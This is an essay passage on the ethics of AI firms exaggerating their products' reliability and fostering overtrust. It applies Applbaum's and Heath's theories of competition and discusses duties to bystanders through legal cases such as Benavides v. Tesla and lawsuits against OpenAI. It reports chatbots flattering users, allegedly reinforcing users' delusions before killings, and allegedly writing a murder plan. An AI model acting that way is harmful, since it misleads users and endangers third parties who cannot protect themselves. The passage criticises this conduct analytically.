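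People expect companies to exaggerate, but that doesn't mean they agree to be misled. Applbaum, quoted in Heath's *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), observes that someone buying a used car may fully expect the dealer to deceive her about its defects. She may buy it anyway because she needs a car and the other dealers may be no better. Similarly, a woman who can't afford an accountant may use a tax assistant even though she knows that all such firms oversell their software. She has chosen the product over having no help, but she hasn't given the firm permission to mislead her.

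Another problem with the appeal to expectation is that a firm gains nothing from an exaggeration if its customers allow for it. If the firm told them that the tax assistant was right 95% of the time, they would assume 85%, check its answers and refuse to pay 6 per question. So if the exaggeration makes money, some customers must not have fully allowed for it. Customers who allow for it will also discount what honest firms tell them, so a rival whose assistant really is right 95% of the time will struggle to convince them.

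The rules of the industry may well permit a confident tone and a vague warning. But Applbaum argues that the rules of a practice are only facts about it, and can permit or even require terrible things. One of his examples is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI and later executed him with the same professional detachment. Lawmakers can also be right to allow something that is wrong for a firm to do. A law against every misleading boast would be expensive to enforce and would catch many harmless ones, so a sensible legislature allows some of them, even though the firms that make them are still misleading people.

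Applbaum takes the argument from fairness more seriously. People who willingly benefit from a shared practice should accept their share of its burdens, so a player who gains from bluffing can hardly complain when someone bluffs him. This could justify two AI companies in hiding their plans from each other, because each gains from being able to do so. It doesn't justify exaggerating to their users, who gain nothing from the companies' freedom to exaggerate.

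AI assistants may do far more good than harm, but that justifies offering them, not exaggerating their accuracy. An exaggeration can also do more good than harm. Suppose some sceptics think the tax assistant is nearly always wrong and won't pay 2 per question for it. An advertisement that claims 95% accuracy persuades them to use it, and they gain 0.5 per question even though they don't check the answers. The same advertisement persuades well-informed customers to stop checking, which cuts their gain from 3.5 to 0.5 per question. If it wins over seven sceptics for each careful customer it misleads, the sceptics gain 3.5 in total and the careful customer loses 3, for a net gain of 0.5.

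The careful customer could still object, because she has lost 3 so that other people could gain. Applbaum thinks we have to justify a harm to each person who suffers it, so a favourable total isn't enough. He accepts that someone who cares only about the total would have no deep objection. Even on that view, the firm had a much better choice, which was to convince the sceptics of the true figure. They would then have checked the answers and gained 3.5 each, and the careful customer would have lost nothing.

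A firm can't justify misleading its customers by saying that a rival would have misled them anyway, even if that is true, just as a thief can't justify stealing an unlocked bicycle by saying that someone else would have taken it. The firm has a better defence if the rival would have done something worse, because misleading customers a little might then protect them from being misled a lot. Applbaum accepts that this can happen, but thinks that professional adversaries can rarely show it.

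Employees have a duty to shareholders, but that doesn't justify wronging users, because nobody can acquire a right to wrong a third person by promising someone else to do it. Applbaum imagines a country called Badland, where selfish people cheat and poison one another, and a neighbouring country called Roland, where people do the same things as trustees for somebody else. The people of Roland are proud of their virtue because they are serving their clients. A product manager who makes an assistant more flattering for the shareholders' sake could easily think the same way and say that she is only doing her job.

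### Why competition permits some conduct

Some conduct that would otherwise be unkind must be acceptable in competition, or no shop could cut its prices to win a neighbour's customers. Heath tries to explain which conduct is acceptable and why.

He begins with a running race that the most gifted runner would win if nobody trained. When the others start training, she has to train too. She still wins, but everyone has given up hours every day, so the runners as a group would be better off if none of them trained. We encourage training anyway because it gives the public a better race and usually improves the runners' health. If one runner takes steroids, the others face the same pressure to follow, but steroids do serious long-term damage. Whether competition is healthy therefore depends on whether its rules limit people to methods that do enough good for others.

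Two shops with unsold stock would both earn more if they kept their prices high, but each cuts its prices to attract the other's customers, which benefits the customers at the shops' expense. Everyone else can also learn from the resulting prices how scarce different goods are, which helps society avoid waste. A firm may therefore cut prices or improve its products without asking how it would feel if a rival did the same. On this view, an AI company does nothing wrong if it ruins a competitor by selling a more accurate assistant for less.

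A firm may not compete by exploiting what customers can't see. Heath gives the example of Hungary, where lead poisoning spread across the country in 1994, soon after food production was privatised. Investigators eventually traced it to paprika. Manufacturers had been adding ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead, to improve the spice's colour. So many did this that officials had all the paprika in the country taken off the shelves and destroyed. Shoppers could see the colour but not the lead, so producers who used no paint came under pressure to copy those who did.

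A confident tone can work like the paint, because users notice it at once, take it as a sign of quality and can't easily check whether the quality is there. The tone is less dangerous than the paint, since a confident answer does no harm when it is right. But honest producers face much the same pressure as in the game with two AI firms.

Heath doesn't think obeying the law is enough, because the law is too blunt to catch every abuse. For example, a food company might describe a product as "now fat free" when it never contained any fat. The description is true, and regulators would find it hard to ban, but it attracts customers only because they don't know the product's history.

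He developed these ideas in *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023), which compares business with war. Philosophers who study war ask when a country may fight and, separately, how its soldiers must behave. Heath likewise asks when a society is justified in having markets and, separately, how people must behave in them, which he calls *jus in mercatu*. A firm can therefore compete unjustly in a justified market, as a soldier can commit a war crime while fighting on the right side. Firms may decide out of self-interest how much to sell, what to charge and how to make production cheaper. But they must not collude or create or exploit information asymmetries, and they must show restraint when they have market power, limit the costs they impose on outsiders and avoid making contracts more costly.

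### Heath's five rules

The most general of the 2007 paper's five rules for firms is not to exploit market failures, such as information asymmetries. Heath doesn't object to profit as such, and according to a review of his 2014 book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, he blames unethical behaviour on the exploitation of market imperfections. A firm that charges 6 per question for the tax assistant breaks the rule, because nobody who knew the facts would pay that. So does a firm that charges 2 but takes customers from a candid rival by sounding more certain. A firm that wins customers by being more accurate doesn't break it, even if some of them trust it too much.

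The rule may also require firms to tell buyers when they are mistaken. The philosopher Christopher McMahon, who proposed a similar theory in 1981, thought that sellers must correct any mistaken beliefs buyers have about what they are buying. In *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach*, Moriarty (2019) says that the two theories are fundamentally the same, and that Heath also forbids firms to trade with people they believe are seriously mistaken. If so, the farmer in *Smith v Hughes* should have told the trainer that his oats were new, and the tax assistant's maker must correct users' overtrust even though journalists caused it.

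Firms must also obey the law, even when breaking it would be profitable. Heath thinks regulations are moral constraints and not merely incentives, so he rejects treating a small fine as a business expense. If the law forbids unsupported claims about a system's accuracy, a firm shouldn't make them, however small the fine.

Exploiting loopholes is wrong too. A tennis player who keeps stopping to retie her shoelaces may break no rule, but she is trying to unnerve her opponent. An AI firm does something similar if it trains its model on the questions in a public test and then advertises the score. So does a firm that displays a warning only to protect itself in court, while its advertisements show people relying on every answer.

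Heath thinks a firm should not copy a rival's unfair tactics, even if it loses as a result. If a competing assistant flatters its users, the firm may respond by making its own assistant cheaper, more useful or more pleasant, but not by flattering users into trusting it too much.

Heath's last rule, which has no close parallel in sport, is that firms should not oppose new rules that aim to correct a market failure. The oil industry fought the ban on leaded petrol, and American carmakers lobbied against compulsory seat belts. Heath calls this doubly unethical, because the firms profited from a market failure and then spent money to preserve it. The rule is a useful test of whether an AI company is sincere when it says competition leaves it no choice. That claim is not very convincing if the company lobbies against a law that would make every developer publish its error rates.

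As Heath states it, though, this rule is too strict. A law meant to reduce overtrust can still be badly designed, for example if it demands a single accuracy figure for an assistant that does thousands of tasks. A company should be free to oppose a law like that, especially if it proposes one that would work better.

### Pressure as an excuse

Heath admits that competition would probably stop any company from following all his rules in the near term. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue, 2022) shows that he goes further in his 2014 book, where he writes that a firm would quickly disappear from the market if it were the only one to respect such constraints. But he also insists that other people's wrongdoing doesn't cancel anyone's obligations.

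Heath concludes that competitive pressure may excuse a firm for competing unfairly but can never justify it. An athlete who takes steroids puts all the others at a disadvantage, whereas a surgeon who performs unnecessary operations puts no pressure on other surgeons to do the same. Business people constantly face the kind of pressure that the athletes do.

The strength of the excuse should depend on what the firm stood to lose. A small company facing bankruptcy has a better excuse than a large one facing slower growth. A firm that made its assistant more flattering to reach a target like OpenAI's 2025 goal of 5% more daily users would have a poor excuse, because missing the target would not ruin the company. A firm that started the race to sound confident also has a weaker excuse than one that joined late and reluctantly.

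An excuse leaves the firm with duties that a justification would remove. The clerk who helped cheat a customer should tell her as soon as he safely can and help her get her money back. Similarly, a firm that copies its rivals under pressure should still warn users who are in serious danger, compensate people for the losses it causes, and become candid again once competitive pressure allows.

### Does the theory work in real markets?

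Heath's critics doubt that his rules follow from his reasons for them. He forbids firms to exploit market failures because such failures make markets inefficient. But according to the economic theory of the second best, removing one flaw from a market that has several doesn't necessarily make it more efficient. Moriarty gives the example of a government that subsidises oil, coal and gas. Adding a subsidy for solar power might be better than abolishing one of the existing subsidies. Since real markets always have several flaws, he argues, we can't assume that following Heath's rules would make them more efficient. Etye Steinberg made a similar objection in 2017.

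The tax assistant shows how serious this is. Suppose that each answer costs the firm 1 to supply.

| | Customer's gain | Firm's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 6, informed customer (doesn't buy) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Price of 6, overtrusting customer | −3.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Price of 2, informed customer | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Price of 2, overtrusting customer | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The total is highest when the price is low and the customer is informed. But if the price stays at 6, telling her the truth reduces the total from 1.5 to 0, because she stops buying. A firm that cared only about the total would then leave her uninformed and keep selling to her.

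Heath could reply that a market is valuable because both sides gain from each exchange, and that the customer who pays 6 loses. This reply would count against the sale at 6 but not a sale at 2, where the overtrusting customer gains 0.5 and the firm gains 1, even if the firm lied to make the sale. Moriarty makes the same point about fraud in general, which can leave a confused buyer better off.

Endörfer and Larue think Heath's theory is either too demanding or not demanding enough. If firms have to do whatever a perfectly efficient market would require, they need information that nobody has. A factory that pollutes a river would have to know exactly how much pollution its customers would accept in return for cheaper goods. But if firms only have to make deals that benefit both sides, a monopolist may overcharge people who would rather pay too much than go without.

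Firms' lack of information is less of a problem with overtrust than with pollution. A firm can't calculate the ideal number of warnings, but it can know that its assistant is right 85% of the time and that the advertised figure is 95%, and it can withdraw the advertisement without an economic model.

Endörfer and Larue also point out that an efficient market can do terrible harm. If apples of a new colour become fashionable, a grower of the old kind who has no savings might starve, even though nobody exploited a market failure. A translator could likewise lose her livelihood to an AI system that everyone trusts exactly as much as they should. Neither Heath's rules nor complete honesty about the system's accuracy would protect her.

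They also object to Heath's hope that ethics will fill the gaps in the law. They argue that if firms exploit customers out of indifference, a moral rule won't change the firms' behaviour. That is probably true of some firms, but companies also contain people who disagree. Some OpenAI staff objected to the sycophantic update before its release, and a rule that the whole industry recognised might have given their objections more weight.

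Endörfer and Larue would keep the requirement that both sides benefit and add two others. Firms must not discriminate, and they must not exploit market failures when they can foresee serious harm. The last requirement is easier to apply than a duty to make markets efficient, and it would prohibit a company from profiting from misplaced trust in its advice about chest pains. It applies less clearly to a traveller who pays €20 too much for a hotel because of a hidden payment.

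Moriarty worries that a duty to disclose everything would discourage people from finding things out. An investment analyst would have little reason to study a company if she had to share her discoveries with everyone she traded with. An AI firm can fairly use this argument to keep its training methods secret. It has a weaker case for hiding its error rate, because it would have to test its product anyway to improve it.

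Forrester (2024), in *The Generalized Market Failures Approach*, thinks the theory should apply to everyone in a market, including consumers, workers and investors. If he is right, a hotel that pays for a secret recommendation from the holiday assistant does wrong, as does the assistant's maker, and an investor who profits from the arrangement may too. He also allows people to benefit from a market failure as long as they compensate those it harms. The tax assistant's maker might do so by paying any penalties that result from wrong answers, which would also remove much of its incentive to exaggerate. But compensation can't make up for a death, and it doesn't reach people who never learn that they have lost anything, such as the traveller who never sees the better hotel.

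### What the customer would complain about

A customer who discovers that a firm knowingly gave her a false accuracy figure will say that it lied to her, and is unlikely to complain that it made the market less efficient. Heath's theory seems to misplace the wrong by treating the lie as a wrong to the economy rather than to her.

The problem is clearest in *Ethics for Capitalists*, where Heath argues that dishonesty in selling is permissible unless it damages trust so badly that people avoid trading. This standard would give the most protection to suspicious customers, who stop buying as soon as they hear of a few lies, and the least to customers who go on trusting a firm whatever it does. A theory that is supposed to cover overtrust should protect the trusting customers more.

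A defender of Heath could answer that a rule may have a general purpose even though each breach of it has a particular victim. Football bans dangerous tackles partly to keep the game worth playing, but a player who breaks his leg in one has his own complaint against the man who tackled him. Similarly, efficiency might explain why markets need a rule against deception, even though the person a firm wrongs by breaking it is the customer it deceives.

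This answer is reasonable, but the customer's complaint is about how the firm treated her rather than about efficiency. The firm gave her a false belief, used a weakness in her judgement or took advantage of her mistake, and any of these can be wrong even when she comes out slightly ahead. Heath's theory is more useful for separating fair ways of beating a rival from unfair ones. A company may take all of a rival's customers by offering a better and cheaper product, but if it takes them by merely sounding better, it wrongs them and puts an honest rival under pressure to deceive its own customers.

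### The careful developer's argument

Some AI developers believe they are more careful than their rivals, and some of them must be right. Such a developer could argue that if it is candid while its rivals exaggerate, it will lose users, revenue and eventually its influence over how AI develops, and less careful companies will then control the technology. On this view, it should match its rivals' conduct for now so that it can do more good later. This is a version of the claim that someone else would do worse, and it could be true.

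Suppose a careful firm and a careless firm each have 50 customers. The careless firm's customers lose 3 each through overtrust. The careful firm's customers lose nothing if it is candid, or 2 each if it exaggerates, but somewhat less than its rival.

| What the careful firm does | Loss to its own customers | Loss to the rival's customers | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays candid and keeps 30 customers | 0 | 70 × 3 = 210 | 210 |
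| Stays candid and keeps 10 customers | 0 | 90 × 3 = 270 | 270 |
| Exaggerates and keeps all 50 | 50 × 2 = 100 | 50 × 3 = 150 | 250 |

Exaggerating reduces the total loss only if candour would leave the firm with fewer than 17 customers. A firm that would keep 30 does less harm by staying candid and losing the other 20. If it copied its rival completely, its own customers would also lose 3 each. The total loss would then be 300, and staying in business would have protected nobody from overtrust.

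Even when the total loss falls, some customers end up worse off. The 10 who would have stayed with a candid firm now lose 2 each so that 40 others lose 2 each instead of 3. The firm could spare those 10 by offering a candid version to anyone who wants one.

The developer may say that it cares less about these losses than about losing its influence on safety research, industry standards and the law. That influence could be worth a great deal, but it is very hard to measure, and the developer has an incentive to overestimate it. Every other developer can make the same argument. If each believes that it is the careful one, they will all match one another's exaggerations, and the result will be the same as if none of them had cared.

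For the argument to succeed, all of the following would have to be true:

- Candour would cost the developer most of its influence, and not merely some growth.
- It could not make up the loss honestly, for example with lower prices, better accuracy or independent tests that prove its reliability.
- It would still treat users clearly better than its rivals do.
- It would use its influence to do things that its rivals would not, and these would do enough good to outweigh the harm to the users it misleads.
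- It would support rules that forced every developer to be candid, and would stop exaggerating once they were in force.

Some of these conditions are easy to meet. For example, a developer can decide to support better rules. The condition about lost influence is much harder to meet. In the experiments on flattery, people only moderately preferred the chatbot that took their side, and nobody has shown that a leading developer would lose most of its customers by being candid. OpenAI cancelled a model over safety concerns in September 2026 and was still one of the leading developers two months later. To get better evidence, a developer could first try a candid version on some of its users.

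Meeting all five conditions would show that exaggeration does more good than harm, but not that the developer may exaggerate to these particular users. On Applbaum's view, the developer must be able to give each user a reason that she could reasonably accept. Some users might accept being misled a little about film recommendations if it kept a more reckless company from dominating AI, but few would accept being misled about their medicines. The developer also can't ask users whether they accept it, because a user who learns that her assistant overstates its reliability for the sake of the company's influence will stop believing the overstatement.

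## What is owed to people outside the contest

A customer who overtrusts her assistant at least chose to use it, but AI products also affect people who made no such choice. If a landlord asks an assistant whether he may evict a tenant and acts on a wrong answer, the tenant can lose her home even if she has never used AI.

### Players, spectators and prizes

The rival firms in the market for AI assistants are clearly participants in the contest. They chose to compete, they know each other's methods, and they can respond in kind. It is less clear whether users are participants or outsiders, and what firms may do to them depends on which they are.

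If users are players in a game, as in Carr's comparison of business to poker, then a user who overestimates her assistant has lost but has not been wronged. That comparison fits professional buyers much better than it fits someone who asks an assistant for help with her tax return.

If users are spectators, they accept the ordinary risks of the contest, but its organisers have to protect them from dangers they can't see or avoid. This comparison is closer, although users act on the output of developers' products instead of only watching developers compete.

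Users could also be seen as the prize, since firms compete for their money, attention and trust. This view sounds undignified, but it may protect users best. In a custody dispute, the parents' lawyers may attack each other's case as hard as they like, but the court decides by what is best for the child, and neither parent may win by frightening her. Firms may likewise compete for a user, but they may not win her by damaging her judgement. The comparison shouldn't be taken much further, because an adult can decide for herself what is good for her.

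The same person can be in the contest at one time and outside it at another. A woman who threatens to cancel her subscription to get a discount is bargaining, and can hardly complain if the firm bluffs about its lowest price, but she isn't bargaining when she asks the firm's assistant about a pain in her chest.

A bystander neither chose the product nor takes part in the contest, but being a bystander is also a matter of degree. The client of the lawyers who filed invented citations, for example, had chosen the lawyers but not their software. A passenger in a car with driver assistance is less of a bystander than a pedestrian, because the passenger agreed to the ride.

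### When somebody else bears the loss

The worked example changes a good deal if the loss falls on an outsider. Suppose the landlord gains 10 from each right answer and checking costs him 3, as before, but his tenants lose 40 from each wrong answer. He knows the assistant is right 85% of the time, so his trust is perfectly calibrated.

| Average value per question | Without checking | With checking |
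|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Tenants | −6 | 0 |
| Everyone together | 2.5 | 5.5 |

If he thinks only of himself, he won't check, because checking costs him 3 and saves him nothing. The tenants then lose an average of 6 per question. He also wouldn't check if he wrongly believed that the assistant was right 95% of the time, so correcting his overtrust doesn't help the tenants.

Correcting a user's overtrust can help outsiders if he has some stake in their loss. Let *s* be the share of that loss he treats as his own, because he would suffer it too, would have to pay for it or cares about the people affected. He checks the assistant's answer when (1 − *p*) × 40 × *s* is greater than 3, where *p* is how likely he thinks the assistant is to be right. If he puts *p* at 85%, he checks when *s* is more than half. At 95%, he doesn't check even if he treats the whole loss as his own. Overtrust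 can therefore be the main danger to outsiders when the user cares about them or has to pay for his mistakes, but accurate information won't help them if he is indifferent to their loss.

A firm could also do harm even if its gain didn't depend on overtrust. A well-informed landlord would pay up to 8.5 per question, so the firm could charge him 6 and keep him as a customer without anyone being mistaken. The tenants would still lose 6. In Heath's theory, a separate rule against shifting costs onto outsiders prohibits this.

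The remedies that worked for users don't work here either. A clear accuracy figure gives the landlord no reason to check, and even with links that halve the cost of checking, he would spend 1.5 with no benefit to him. But a law that made him compensate his tenants would put him in the same position as the user in the original example, who does check when she knows the true accuracy.

The firm could also check answers itself. Suppose an automatic check costs it 2 per question and catches two-thirds of the wrong answers. The tenants' average loss falls from 6 to 2, so the check saves them 4 at a cost of 2 to the firm. But neither the firm nor its customer gains from the check, so competition gives the firm no reason to add it.

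### Spectators and passers-by

For more than a century, most American courts have applied a limited-duty rule to baseball. A stadium owner must screen the most dangerous seats, behind home plate, and provide enough screened seats for the spectators likely to want one. A fan who sits elsewhere and is injured by a foul ball usually can't recover damages. She chose to come, she knew that balls fly into the stands, and she could have asked for a screened seat or watched the ball. Many fans also prefer an open view and hope to catch a ball, so they benefit from the arrangement that exposes them to the risk.

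The rule covers only risks that are part of the game. In 2009 the Kansas City Royals' mascot threw a hot dog into the crowd, and a spectator, John Coomer, said it hit him in the eye and detached his retina. Missouri's Supreme Court held in 2014 that spectators accept the risks inherent in watching baseball, but that being hit by a thrown hot dog isn't one of them. A second jury later found for the team. Users of an AI assistant might similarly accept mistakes, since nobody knows how to build an assistant that never makes any, without accepting flattery that the firm added to keep them subscribed.

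Knowing about a danger may not be enough to protect people from it. In March 2002 a deflected puck hit Brittanie Cecil, aged 13, at an ice hockey game in Columbus, Ohio, and she died two days later. Fans knew that pucks leave the ice, but a person who knows this may still have no time to duck. The National Hockey League ordered nets behind the goals from the following season. A net protects people who are looking the other way, though it slightly worsens the view for everyone behind it.

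Spectators may also misjudge a danger that the organisers can measure better. At the Le Mans 24-hour race in 1955, Pierre Levegh's Mercedes struck another car and flew into an earth bank beside the crowd, and the wreckage killed more than 80 spectators. They knew that racing was dangerous, but most couldn't judge whether the bank would stop a car. The cars had become far faster since the circuit opened in the 1920s, and its protection had not kept up. A developer that releases a much more capable model is in a similar position to the organisers, because it can find out whether its old safeguards still work and the public mostly can't.

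These spectators had all gone to watch, but the landlord's tenant is more like someone walking past the ground. In *Bolton v Stone*, an English case, a cricket ball hit Bessie Stone on the road outside her house in 1947. Batsmen had hit balls into the road only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords decided in 1951 that the club had not been negligent. Her claim failed because the risk of injury was so small, and her knowledge of cricket made no difference. Lord Reid, one of the judges, added that a club shouldn't play at a ground if it can't do so without putting passers-by at substantial risk.

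### Civilians in war

The law of war gives outsiders protection that doesn't depend on consent. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires armies to distinguish between civilians and combatants and to direct attacks only at military targets. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who aren't sure whether someone is a civilian have to assume that she is. Similarly, an AI firm that isn't sure whether a person knowingly accepted a risk has a reason to assume that she didn't.

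Soldiers must also take precautions to protect civilians. They have to check their targets, choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm, and warn civilians of an attack when circumstances permit. Civilians who don't leave after a warning keep their civilian status. If AI firms followed the same principle, a notice telling people to check important information wouldn't end a firm's duty to those who ignored it, let alone to those who never saw it.

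Under the protocol, one army's violations also don't release its enemy from its obligations towards civilians. Competitive pressure might give a firm some excuse in how it treats users, but the protocol's stricter rule seems right for outsiders. A firm that drops a safeguard because its rivals have dropped theirs is shifting the harm from their contest onto people who have no part in it.

War is a poor guide to how much harm is acceptable, however. The protocol allows an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians if their deaths would not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. An army can say that it is fighting for its country's survival, but a firm can't call a stranger's death proportionate to a 5% rise in daily users. An AI firm also usually harms outsiders less directly than a pilot who drops a bomb, because the harm comes through a user who makes his own decision.

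### Bystanders in product law

Product law deals more directly with companies whose customers injure other people. In the early twentieth century, an American manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to whoever had bought from it. Donald MacPherson bought his Buick from a dealer, and one of its wooden wheels later collapsed and threw him out. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court ruled that a maker owes care to the people it can expect to use a product, if carelessness would make that product dangerous. He pointed out that the dealer was almost the only person certain not to drive the car, so it would be odd if Buick had to protect only the dealer. A firm that sells AI software to hospitals is in much the same position, since its mistakes will harm patients rather than the purchasing department.

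MacPherson was a customer, but *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969) dealt with harm to people who had bought nothing. Sandra Elmore's nearly new Rambler swerved across the road, allegedly because its drive shaft had come loose, and hit an oncoming car, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is liable to bystanders for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. It added that bystanders may deserve more protection than buyers when their injuries are foreseeable, because they have no chance to inspect the car or choose a reputable maker.

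That reasoning applies well to AI. A user can compare assistants, read the warnings and check an answer, but the people affected by her decision often don't know that she used an assistant.

| Person | Agreed to the risk | Can act on a warning | Can protect herself | Benefits from the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball spectator | Largely | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Civilian in war | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Perhaps, if her side wins |
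| Bystander in a car crash | Only to ordinary traffic | Rarely | Rarely | Indirectly |
| User of an AI assistant | In part | Yes, if it is specific | When she can check the answer | Usually |
| Person harmed by a user's decision | No | Rarely | Rarely | Indirectly, if at all |

Benefiting someone seems the weakest reason for owing them less. A town that gains jobs from a factory can still complain if the factory poisons its water. Their consent is a stronger reason, but only if they knew roughly what they were accepting. Their ability to protect themselves mainly affects which remedy they are owed. A warning may be enough for people who can act on it, but if they can't, the firm has to make the product safer.

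The analogy with cars is weaker when a product harms someone by influencing its user. A drive shaft can fail regardless of what the driver believes, but a chatbot's answer hurts nobody until a user acts on it. *Benavides v. Tesla* falls between these cases, because the car did the damage while the driver was relying on it.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the SUV. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

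Autopilot could keep the car in its lane and adjust its speed, but McGee was supposed to watch the road. He told the jury he had thought of it as a copilot that would help if he made a mistake, which is a clear case of overtrust. He also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reports that Tesla argued the driver was entirely at fault because he was distracted. The victims' side argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had done too little to make sure they paid attention. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, also said the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people (Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*).

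In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, and Tesla's share came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $243 million in all. Under Florida law a defendant normally pays only its own share of the losses, so the victims could recover the rest only from McGee, who had already settled with them.

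Dividing fault this way makes sense between Tesla and McGee, but it can leave bystanders without full compensation. If a driver who is 67% at fault has no money, the people he hit lose two-thirds of their compensation, although they did nothing wrong. Some American states avoid this by letting the victim collect everything from either wrongdoer, who can then try to recover the other's share. That seems fairer to bystanders, though it can make a large company pay for much more harm than it caused.

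The jury could blame both the driver and the product. McGee shouldn't have looked away, but Tesla could expect some drivers to do so, and more of them if they trusted the car to drive itself. Warnings to the driver could not have alerted Benavides, but Tesla could have reduced the danger without relying on McGee's judgement, for example by disabling Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set aside the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On July 9, several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for business interests, argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver mainly responsible (Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive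 Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026)). A coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce objects to a duty to install safety features that are not industry standard. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

The Chamber's objection has some merit, because a jury judging a car years later may underestimate how hard a feature was to develop. But if following industry standards were a complete defence, carmakers could all leave out a safeguard that protects only strangers, and competition protects outsiders least in that situation.

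Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also wants the verdict overturned, or the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A month earlier, he had brought Florida's suit against OpenAI. The legal claims differ, so the two positions are not strictly inconsistent, but both cases concern a company whose customers allegedly trusted its product too much.

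### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at her home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself. For months he had told ChatGPT that he believed people were conspiring against him. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT turned him against his mother when it should have challenged his delusions and directed him to real help (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). It describes Adams as an innocent third party who had never used ChatGPT and couldn't protect herself from "a danger she could not see".

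This is close to the reasoning in *Elmore*, but causation is much harder to prove here. A broken drive shaft makes a car swerve whoever is driving, whereas most people who talk to a flattering chatbot hurt nobody, and Soelberg might have become violent without one. The estate would need to show that ChatGPT made a real difference, and the conversations alone don't reveal what he would have done without it.

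Soelberg's estate has sued OpenAI separately in federal court. OpenAI argued the case was too similar to one pending in a state court, but Judge Richard Seeborg let it proceed in April 2026, according to Courthouse News. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that he distinguished claims about violence to another person from claims about suicide. A company might have had good reason to expect one kind of harm but not the other. On the estates' accounts, the same conversations wronged both the man who trusted ChatGPT and the woman he killed. Her claim seems stronger in one respect, because nobody can say she should have been more sceptical.

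James Gates of North Carolina made similar allegations in November 2026. He survived an alleged poisoning and is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman over his estranged wife's use of ChatGPT (Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026)). He alleges that it fed her delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced, and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. The first complaint is that ChatGPT agreed too readily, and the second is that it helped with a crime. They are separate because a chatbot that refused every request for help with a murder could still make a marriage more dangerous by confirming everything a wife feared about her husband.

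Most harm of the first kind will be far smaller. In the experiments where a chatbot took people's side in a quarrel, they became less willing to apologise, and the person who didn't get the apology was an outsider too. He wasn't in the conversation to give his own version, so an assistant that aimed for accuracy would be slow to judge him.

### What OpenAI knew about dangerous users

In other cases, outsiders complain less about what ChatGPT told a user than about what OpenAI did once it had reason to think he was dangerous. An anonymous woman sued OpenAI on April 9, 2026, saying that ChatGPT had deepened her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that the company did nothing after she warned it. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before, when it was first informed of the situation. Within about a week, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers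 his chat logs (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

She claims, among other things, that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). This test is a poor fit for an outsider because it measures the product against what its buyers expect. If OpenAI persuaded every customer that ChatGPT sometimes encourages delusions, their expectations would fall and the product might pass, but she would be no safer. A test that weighed the danger to everyone against the cost of reducing it would suit her better.

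The largest group of cases concerns the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two members of her family and six people at the school before killing herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her account for gun violence in June 2025, and the company closed it without telling the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it didn't know about until after the shooting. Altman later apologised.

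Families of seven victims sued in April, and 30 more people who had been at the school sued in September (Bond 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that its public relations side overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations played any part in the decision.

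In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits so that they could go ahead in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In another motion, made public on December 7, OpenAI denies having the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026)). OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that her use fell by over 90% after she complained about the newer version.

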